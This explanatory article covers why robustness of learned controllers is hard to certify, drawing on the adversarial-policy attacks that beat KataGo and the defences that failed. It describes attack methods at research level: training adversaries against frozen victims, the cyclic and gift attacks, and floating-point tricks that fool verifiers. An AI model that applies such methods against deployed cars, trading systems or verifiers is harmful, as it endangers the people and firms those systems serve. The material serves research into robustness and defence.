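# Why adversarial robustness is hard to certify in safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles and automated trading

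## What it means to certify robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a system to keep a required property, such as staying clear of the car ahead, even when an opponent chooses the system's inputs within stated limits. It matters most for learned controllers, which are programs, usually neural networks, that control a physical or financial process and get their behaviour from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. The braking software of a self-driving car may be a learned controller, as may an automated trader that decides when to buy and sell. Both operate among people and other programs with their own goals, and their failures can kill people or lose a great deal of money. Certifying such a system means giving grounds to believe that it will keep the required property against every opponent within the limits, including those nobody has tested.

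A strong record against ordinary opponents is not enough to certify that a system is robust. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program well beyond human strength, even though amateurs could beat the programs they trained.

### Average and worst case

Developers usually measure a learned system by its average. Let $h$ be the system, $x$ an input, $y$ the right response, and $\ell$ a loss that is 0 when the system responds correctly and 1 when it fails. The average loss is an expectation over the distribution $Q$ of typical inputs:

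$$R_{\text{avg}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

Worst-case loss is a maximum over the set $X$ of allowed inputs, where $y(x)$ is the right response to $x$:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(h)=\max_{x\in X}\ \ell(h(x),y(x))$$

The second formula omits the distribution $Q$ because an adversary can search for rare inputs. An input that occurs once in a million hours of driving therefore counts as much as one that occurs every minute.

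Research on image classifiers mostly uses a mixture of the two. The "adversarial risk" that *Ignition Phase* (2025) defines starts from a typical input and then lets the opponent move it by a distance of at most $\delta$:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\delta}\ell(h(x'),y)\Big]$$

A toy controller shows how much these numbers can differ. It receives the gap to the car ahead and the closing speed, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the right response is always to brake. The controller does so except in a small square in the middle of the range, 0.01 on each side, where training left a fault. If typical situations are spread evenly over the range, the controller is right in 99.99% of them, so $R_{\text{avg}}$ is 0.0001. Ten thousand random tests would have about a 37% chance of missing the square entirely. If an opponent can corrupt each sensor reading by up to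 0.01, they can trigger the fault from anywhere in a larger square, 0.03 on each side, so $R_{\text{adv}}$ is 0.0009. An opponent who drives the car ahead can choose when to slow down so that the gap and closing speed fall inside the faulty square, which makes $R_{\text{worst}}$ equal to 1.

Real networks can have the same defect in a form that is much harder to detect. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. After 50 million training points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then moved points along the surface of their sphere in whatever direction raised the network's loss. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting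 points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The same attack found no errors when the spheres had fewer than 100 dimensions.

The cause is partly geometric. On a sphere of high dimension, even a small region lies close to most of the surface. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$, where $p$ is the accuracy, $n$ the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $n=500$ and an error rate of 1%, this expression is about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to about 0.23. It is uncertain how much of this applies to cameras or market data, because real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

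Another of their experiments depends less on the theorem. The researchers set a simpler network to classify every point correctly, then continued training it in the usual way. This training lowered its average loss but steeply raised its worst-case loss, and within 1,000 steps the attack found errors again.

### The parts of a certificate

A robustness certificate is a statement of the following form, together with the evidence for it:

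$$\forall x\in X,\ \forall d\in D:\ \text{property } P \text{ holds for } M(x,d)$$

To certify robustness is to show that property $P$ holds for every input $x$ in the set $X$ and every disturbance $d$ in the set $D$. A certificate has four parts: the model $M$ of the system, the allowed inputs $X$ and disturbances $D$, the property $P$, and the evidence that $P$ holds throughout $X$ and $D$. For the toy controller, $M$ is the braking rule, $X$ is the full range of gaps and speeds, $D$ is the set of sensor errors of up to 0.01, and $P$ is the requirement to brake. Here $P$ does not hold everywhere, as a single point in the faulty square shows. An engineer could remove the square and a margin around it from $X$, and $P$ would then hold for all the remaining inputs. The new certificate would be valid but nearly worthless, because the driver ahead could still create the gaps and speeds that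 the engineer removed.

Most published certificates cover only one neural network $f$ and the neighbourhood $X$ of one input $x^*$, which is far less than a whole car on a road. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the usual task as proving that every $x$ with $\|x-x^*\|_p\le\epsilon$ gets the same label as $x^*$. Such a proof covers one photograph and its near copies, and the next photograph needs a new proof. It also doesn't show that the label is correct, since a label can be stable and wrong. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input and therefore has a certificate at every point. An image that an attacker has already altered can also be certified.

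*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division for whole systems into a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces the evidence. The world model has to describe every safety-relevant effect the system may have, and where it cannot be exact, it should err towards including too much. Few existing certificates for neural networks come close to meeting this requirement.

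### Opponents and what they can reach

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a learned system respond wrongly. The standard method is to compute how the network's loss changes with each component of the input, take a small step that raises the loss, pull the result back within the allowed distance of the original, and repeat. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the idea to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that this kind of optimisation works on neural networks. Attackers have since applied the method to speech, video and text, and to printed objects such as spectacle frames that fool face recognition.

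A controller is harder to certify than a classifier because its actions change what it observes next. The rule that maps observations to actions is its *policy*. The controller and its surroundings, each affecting the other over time, form a *closed loop*. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe this loop for adaptive cruise control. The lead car accelerates or brakes as its driver chooses, noisy sensors measure the gap and the speeds, the controller chooses an acceleration, and that acceleration changes the next gap. In the certificate, $x$ is now a starting state, $d$ is a whole history of disturbances, and $P$ must hold throughout the drive. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, make the same distinction between open-loop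 verification, which checks the outputs of a network in isolation, and closed-loop verification, which checks the process that the network controls.

Closed loops also let an attacker use an *adversarial policy*, an agent that is trained to make one particular opponent, the *victim*, fail and that uses only moves open to any participant. The Go attackers, for example, only placed stones and passed. Because no single observation has to be corrupt, a filter that looks for tampered inputs may find nothing.

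A *threat model* specifies what the attacker knows, wants and can change, and what resources the attacker has. With full access, the attacker can inspect the victim's architecture and parameters and compute gradients directly. With query-only access, the attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs, which is often enough. NIST reports that recent attacks of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with no access to the victim can build an attack on a substitute and hope that it also works on the victim. Wang and colleagues could evaluate KataGo's network on any board position but could not read its weights, and the victim did not learn during the attack. Anyone who can run a copy of a product can attack it under the same conditions. Their attack also worked against other Go programs that it had not trained on.

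How much an experiment shows about robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knew. If a query-only attack fails, an attacker with full access may still succeed. A proof over all of $D$ holds regardless of what the attacker knows, because it covers every disturbance in $D$, however the attacker found it. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who can cause a disturbance outside $D$.

### Searching for failures and proving there are none

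A specification states precisely which inputs are allowed and what property the system must have. *Falsification* is the search for an allowed input that violates the specification, and *verification* is a proof that no such input exists. One counterexample proves that the system violates the specification, but a search that finds nothing is inconclusive, as Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan stress. A failed proof attempt is also inconclusive, because the method may be unable to prove that a safe system is safe. Both approaches bound the distance from a given input to the nearest error. If an attack finds an error at distance 0.18, the nearest error is at most 0.18 away. If a proof covers a radius of 0.05, no error lies within that radius.

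*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification from two other purposes of testing, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A developer deciding which fault to repair first needs to know the most likely failure more than the most exotic one. Likelihood is a poor guide against an opponent, who can deliberately create conditions that would otherwise be rare.

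A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always answers safe or unsafe. Either quality is easy to achieve alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that runs an attack and returns "safe" whenever the attack fails counts as complete, as Szász and colleagues note of such heuristic searches, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is safe. Soundness is therefore essential for certification, and scoring in the annual contest for these tools reflects that priority. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that tools received 10 points for a correct proof or a genuine counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

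A certifier based on a sound algorithm can still be unsound if the code has errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* that attackers could exploit earlier certifiers, some of which relied on approximations that can give the wrong bound. To address this, they wrote a certifier and proved its code correct.

### Proof, statistical bound and approval

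The word "certify" has three uses in this field, and they support very different conclusions. Mathematicians and computer scientists use it to mean proving that $P$ holds for every element of $X$ and $D$ within the model. Such a proof does not establish whether $P$ holds outside the model.

Others mean a statistical bound, which has some small chance of being wrong. Such bounds differ in what they cover. If the toy controller passed 30,000 random tests without a failure, its developer could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on at most one typical input in 10,000. The claim would be true even with the faulty square still there, because it concerns $R_{\text{avg}}$. *Randomized smoothing* instead classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the most common answer, and computes a distance within which no disturbance can change that answer. This guarantee can be wrong only because of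 chance in the sampling. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a weaker target, a property that holds for most disturbances rather than all. This is a compromise between average-case training, which is accurate but brittle, and worst-case training, which is robust but overcautious. It may be sensible against random noise, but an opponent will aim for the disturbances that the guarantee leaves out.

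A regulator's approval is a legal decision that a product, such as the aircraft and medical devices Dalrymple and colleagues mention, may go into service. It may draw on proofs and statistics, but it is neither. Confusing the different senses of "certified" does harm. Cullen and colleagues worry that an operator who hears that a model is "certified" will see no need for other security measures, even though the certificate gives only a distance around certain inputs.

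### Where a certificate can break

The specification may leave out what the attacker will do. Cullen and colleagues point out that a limit on how much each pixel can change is unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted image, and the driver in the toy example changed no pixels. The format for writing specifications can also be too limited. According to Ladner and colleagues, the contest's first standard format could not express properties that involve running the same network several times, as a controller does when it acts step after step. A version that can express them appeared only in 2026.

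When the evidence for robustness comes from searching for successful attacks, the search may have missed some. NIST describes a history in which researchers tested defences against weak attacks and published them, and stronger attacks then broke them.

Proof avoids that problem but can require a lot of computation. Exact verification is NP-complete for common networks, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with network size in the worst case. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that verification becomes difficult in practice for networks with more than a few million neurons. Beyond such limits, a verifier is likely to return "unknown", which leaves the developer without a certificate even though the system may be safe.

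Finally, a correct proof may apply to a different network from the one deployed. Verifiers analyze networks that compute with exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks round. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, and 1 when it does the subtraction first. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave on computers that use a particular precision or order of operations. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Rounding also affects how the contest is judged. A counterexample very close to the boundary may count as a failure on one machine and not on another, so the judges now run each claimed counterexample on a fixed version of the software.

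A system's physical and social surroundings are harder to describe precisely than arithmetic. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who grow used to automated cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. A safety estimate made before that change might no longer hold, even though the car's software is the same.

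## Attacks on game-playing AI and the defences that failed

The attack on KataGo built on *Adversarial Policies* (2019), in which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that compete in pairs. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a finish line. Another research group had already trained both robots through *self-play*, in which agents improve by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves and their opponents.

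Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker to beat it. The training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner. The new blocker won 86% of its games against the runner, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over although nothing had touched it.

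To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by replacing the blocker's observed position with a fixed, typical one. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. So the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Its unfamiliarity alone does not explain this, because blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

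The attack was less effective in other games. In sumo wrestling a player that falls loses, so the adversary could not lie down, and it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of three victims fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. The researchers suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of its observations. The adversary controlled 24 of the numbers a humanoid victim observed, but 15 for a four-legged one. That explanation would fit the results on high-dimensional spheres, but four-legged robots may also simply be harder to topple.

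Freezing the victim turns the attack into an ordinary learning problem. Let $s$ be the state of the game, $a$ the adversary's action, $b$ the victim's action, $\pi_v$ the victim's policy, and $T(s,a,b)$ the distribution over next states. For the attacker, the victim is just part of the surroundings, which follow the rule

$$T_\alpha(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s)}\,[T(s,a,b)]$$

The attacker then searches for the policy that earns the most reward under $T_\alpha$. Standard reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) can do this without any knowledge of the victim's network. Assuming a frozen victim is realistic because, as Gleave and colleagues note, developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

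The researchers also tried the obvious defence, *adversarial training*, training a system on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker, while one trained against both kept most of its skill. When the researchers repeated the attack on the retrained runners, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying in the runner's path and tripping it.

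### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were much clumsier than people, so they may have been vulnerable because they lacked skill. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly to test that explanation. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then explores how the game could continue, using the network to evaluate positions. Each *visit* adds roughly one position to the tree, and more visits make the program stronger. Even without search, the network they attacked, the strongest available at the time, played at the level of a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than the best humans, by the researchers' estimate.

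The adversary played its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It trained only on the adversary's moves in those games, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

The adversary also needed a different kind of tree search. A program that trains by self-play can use its own network to predict both players' moves, since both players are the same program. Those predictions would be wrong against KataGo, so Wang and colleagues had the search query KataGo's network whenever it was KataGo's turn in the tree. The simpler version of this search takes the predicted reply straight from KataGo's network, as if KataGo did no search of its own. An exact version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes. The main results all used the simpler version with 600 visits per move, so the adversary won even though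 its model of KataGo was inaccurate.

The adversary started from random weights and would have learned little from losing every game to a superhuman player, so the researchers trained it against a *curriculum* of gradually stronger victims. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move to a later one each time its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, the researchers gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

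### The pass attack and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players choose to pass their turns in a row.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. Human players agree at the end of a game to remove stones that could not have escaped capture. The rules that KataGo trained under have no such step, so every stone left on the board counts, and an empty area belongs to a player only if no enemy stones border it. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured those stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and it won because its corner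 counted while KataGo's large area did not.

This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. KataGo had trained under the same rules, though a Go player might still object that the adversary won on a technicality. Wang and colleagues easily stopped the attack by adding a hand-written rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games it played.

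The researchers repeated the procedure against the version with the new rule, and the second adversary found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates positions. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of its own stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo can still save its stones by capturing the small group inside, which would be easy for a human player, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty point beside the ring and captures all of it. For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

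This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games when the protected KataGo played without search. At 4,096 visits per move, it won 95.7% of games against that version and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original, so the added rule had not caused the weakness. Search helped KataGo a little, but the adversary still won 82% of games at a million visits per move and 72% at ten million, where a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Those last two win rates come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%.

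Training the attack took 2,223 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for one day. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Later work by an overlapping team gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates were low partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's. People transferred the idea much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost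 certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

### Exploitability and the limits of self-play

A player's *exploitability* is the game version of worst-case loss. It measures how much better the best possible opponent would do against that player than perfect play by both sides would allow:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\,u(\pi',\pi)-v$$

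Here $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the average result that an opponent $\pi'$ gets against the player $\pi$, and $v$ is the opponent's result when both sides play perfectly. Nobody can compute the maximum for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Any trained opponent gives a lower bound on it, but a failed attack doesn't give an upper bound. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, then $v$ is 0.5. A player that loses 97.3% of its games to some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.473, out of a possible 0.5.

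Most amateurs beat the adversary but have no chance against KataGo, so the adversary must be exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo rather than playing better overall. This is *non-transitivity*, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Some theorists had expected non-transitivity to fade in games like Go as players improve, which would leave few such weaknesses in a program that beat every strong opponent. The cyclic attack is evidence against relying on that expectation.

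There was also a theoretical reason to expect self-play to remove such flaws. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Such strategies have zero exploitability. Real training has no such guarantee. It may never converge, or it may settle on a pair of strategies that neither player can improve with small changes, even though a very different strategy would win easily.

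KataGo learns from games against itself, so an error hurts its results only when its opponent, which is also KataGo, exploits it. If both copies wrongly evaluate a ringed group as safe, they are unlikely to attack one, and the training games contain few examples that would correct the error. The adversary started from random weights and was rewarded for beating KataGo, so it could find lines of play that two copies of KataGo would rarely enter.

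The researchers also looked for the error inside the network. They took a position with a closed ring, changed one stone to open the ring, and compared the network's internal activity on the two boards. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th layer diverged sharply. Adversarial training later changed the activity in those same channels. This suggests where the fault lies but does not explain why the network failed to learn what a closed ring means.

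### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a determined defender could make Go AIs robust to adversarial attacks. Go looked like a favourable case for defence because the AI is superhuman, the attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and any amateur can learn to counter the known attack.

The defences were judged by three standards. A program should not make losing blunders that an ordinary human player would avoid. Training an adversary that beats the program should take a lot of computing power. The program should also correct its mistakes quickly when it has more time to search.

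KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defence in December 2022. He started a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily as this training continued. After Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the hardened networks, it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on such positions for much longer.

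The researchers designed the second defence themselves. Over nine rounds, they alternated between training the victim to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new victim. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, so adversarial games made up a far larger share of its training than in KataGo's official run.

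For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They changed the network because the programs known to be vulnerable all appear to use convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings.

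After each defence they trained new adversaries against the finished victim:

| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing power as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
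| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained afresh | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The shares count all of an attacker's training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from. The figure for the vision transformer is therefore misleading, because its attacker began as the original KataGo adversary, which had already trained for about four times as long as the transformer. The extra training against the transformer took roughly 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the 563 GPU-days used to train the transformer. That is still a much larger share than the attackers of the other two defences needed.

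The gift attack was a new kind of attack that exploited Go's rule against recreating an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a situation in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one stone back. The rule forbids that capture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked lost survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input directly marks the moves the rule forbids. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training. The researchers still found another cyclic attack, built around a larger ring, that beat the May 2024 network.

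The nine-round defence failed in a similar way. The final victim beat every adversary from the earlier rounds but lost to new ones whose rings differed mainly in shape, position and the stones inside them. To a person these variations look minor, and capturing the inner group first works against all of them. The victim seems to have learned to handle the rings it had met without learning this general rule. Its training also somewhat weakened its ordinary play. With equal search, the original KataGo network, which had no adversarial training, won 66% of games against it.

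The vision transformer reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits per move and won two of three games against professionals. Although it was not trained against the original KataGo adversary, it lost 2.5% of games to that adversary at 512 visits and 78% to the adapted version at a far higher visit count. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause of the vulnerability, though the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

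### What the defences achieved

The defences did stop the attacks used to train them. The original adversary no longer won against KataGo's hardened networks, and the nine-round victim lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had already faced. Over the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

Newer attacks also took more compute to train and were less effective against victims that used more search. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, against 3,671 for the one that beat the May 2024 network and 7,337 for the last of the nine-round adversaries. The freshly trained attack on the nine-round victim won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack had still won most games at ten million visits. Using a lot of search therefore does protect a defender from some attacks. The final-round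 adversary did better against search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 visits with a trick that an amateur could counter almost every time.

Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute, since each gain in win rate already took more compute against the hardened networks. Tseng and colleagues see generating attacks as the bottleneck, and propose faster attack methods so that a victim can train on many more of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single one, or updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The last idea drops the assumption of a frozen victim and the practice of validating a system once and then leaving it unchanged. More examples may not be enough, because the nine-round victim in their experiments had already played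 a great many games against cyclic attacks.

They ruled out convolution as the sole cause and consider self-play training another likely one. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a later paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, complicates that explanation. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. Both then faced the original cyclic adversary in 720 games that started from positions with rings already on the board. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70% of games and against the mixed network in 24%. So a network can misjudge rings without self-play training, perhaps because large rings are rare in human games too.

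The fall from 70% to 24% is substantial, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. The defences that Tseng and colleagues tested did even better against old attacks, but new attacks then beat them.

KataGo has continued to improve. In April 2026 the project announced a large new network, trained with help from the company ZhiziGo, which now has the highest reliable rating in KataGo's public training run. According to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, the project has also released a transformer-based network that plays significantly better at about the same speed. Both announcements concern ordinary playing strength, and neither mentions cyclic attacks. Higher ratings are weak evidence of resistance to those attacks, because they come from games between KataGo networks, and the original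 flaw persisted through years of such games.

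## What the game results imply for cars and trading

Wang and colleagues ended their paper on KataGo with a warning that similar failures in automated trading or autonomous vehicles could be disastrous. They had tested neither, so the warning depends on how far a result about Go carries over to roads and markets. After their own defences failed, Tseng and colleagues concluded that robustness would probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended real-world applications. The two papers share much the same argument:

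1. KataGo plays far better than any human, so if skill alone made a system robust, KataGo would be robust.
2. An attacker at Go has few options on each turn: a stone on one of at most 361 points, or a pass.
3. The rules are exact. A developer can simulate the game perfectly and always knows who won.
4. Go is adversarial by nature. KataGo faced an opponent in every training game, and it need not give up any strength to become robust, because no opponent can exploit perfect play.
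5. Attackers beat KataGo all the same, and new attacks beat each of the three defences.
6. Driving and trading lack most of these advantages.
7. Developers therefore cannot assume that a learned driver or trader is robust because it performs well.

The fourth premise matters because training an image classifier to resist altered images can make it less accurate on ordinary ones, and driving may involve a similar trade-off. For example, a car that brakes whenever another driver might be hostile would be hard to trick but nearly useless in traffic.

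The game results show that high average skill does not guarantee safety in the worst case. This is a modest conclusion, and one counterexample is enough to establish it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, accepts the distinction in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, where he calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

A long record of ordinary use doesn't guarantee safety either. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) notes that large rings of stones rarely occur in human games, although a simple strategy reliably creates them. This suggests that such a flaw may do little harm until someone looks for it.

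The further claim that robustness will be harder outside Go is less certain, because Go also has disadvantages for a defender. A player must keep moving, and one mistake can permanently lose a large group, whereas a car can often slow down and a trader can stop trading. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and call for similar attacks in other settings.

Nor do the Go results give a failure rate for any car or trading firm. Suppose a fleet of cars makes $N$ trips a year and someone attacks on a fraction $q$ of them. Each attack makes the controller fail with probability $s$, and something outside the controller prevents harm in a fraction $g$ of those failures. The expected number of harmful failures due to attacks is then

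$$N\,q\,s\,(1-g)$$

The Go experiments measured $s$ for particular programs and attackers. Every game was an attack, so $q$ was 1, and nothing outside KataGo could correct its moves, so $g$ was 0. Nobody can calculate a car's crash rate from a 97% win rate without knowing all four numbers for that car.

Past accidents do not supply those numbers. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) cites Knight Capital's $460 million loss from automated trading failures, and deaths caused by faulty autonomous vehicles. These cases show how much is at stake, but they were not attacks.

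### Whether Go programs had a fair chance

One objection is that KataGo's developer built it to win games, not to withstand attacks, whereas a carmaker has to think about safety from the start. In *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) say they tested defences for this reason, since a program that nobody had tried to protect might have been easy to fix. All three defences failed, which answers much of the objection.

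This is only a partial answer, because every defended program still learned mostly through self-play. Other training methods aim more directly at low exploitability. One of them, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeatedly shifts a strategy towards the choices that would have done better in earlier games. Wang and colleagues point out that it has produced a program that beat professional poker players. Another method approximates a Nash equilibrium and can handle Stratego, a board game with about $10^{175}$ times as many possible lines of play as Go. A Go program trained with one of these methods might be much harder to exploit.

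Even so, the protection might not carry over to a road. It depends on the game having only two players and one side's gain equaling the other's loss. Driving has many participants, and their gains and losses do not cancel out. An equilibrium in such a game offers no general protection against someone who departs from it, such as an attacker willing to wreck their own car to cause a crash.

### Six conditions that helped the attacker

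The attack on KataGo succeeded under conditions that were very favourable to the attacker. Driving and trading share only some of them:

| Condition | Go | Driving | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can query a copy of the victim | Yes. Anyone can download KataGo. | Sometimes. A buyer can experiment with a car but may be unable to extract its software. | Rarely. A firm keeps its program on its own machines, and outsiders mostly see orders and prices. |
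| The attacker can try many times | Yes, for the price of computing power. | Not easily on a road, where attempts are slow and dangerous. Simulated attempts are cheap. | Yes, but attempts can cost money and leave records. |
| The attacker uses legitimate moves | Yes. | Often. Any driver may brake, merge or stop. | Often. Any trader may place and cancel orders, though the law forbids some orders meant to mislead. |
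| The attacker profits from success | Only by winning a game. | Seldom directly. | Often directly, since the victim's bad trade can be the attacker's gain. |
| The victim does not change | Yes, in the main experiments. | Usually, between software updates. | Only until the firm adjusts or stops its program. |
| No outside safeguard intervenes | Yes. | No, if the car has separate emergency braking or a person who can take over. | No, if the firm limits its losses or the exchange can halt trading. |

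Secrecy gives a trading firm some protection, but an attacker may be able to practise on a similar system. People used the cyclic attack against other Go programs without access to those programs' weights or network outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one. This would be harder if the closed system had little in common with any public one, as may be true of a trading firm's program.

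Finding the attack took far more attempts than using it. According to Gleave and colleagues, the adversary needed about 200 million training steps before it reliably beat KataGo without search, and another 300 million before it reliably beat a version with 4,096 visits per move. An attacker couldn't make that many attempts on a road, so they would need a copy of the driving policy and a simulator accurate enough that an attack found in it would also work on a real car.

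The result also depended on how long the team kept training the adversary. One of the researchers recalled that, after they had blocked the pass attack, the team considered cancelling the next training run because the adversary wasn't improving. They let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary's win rate jumped. If they had stopped, they might have concluded that the repaired KataGo was safe.

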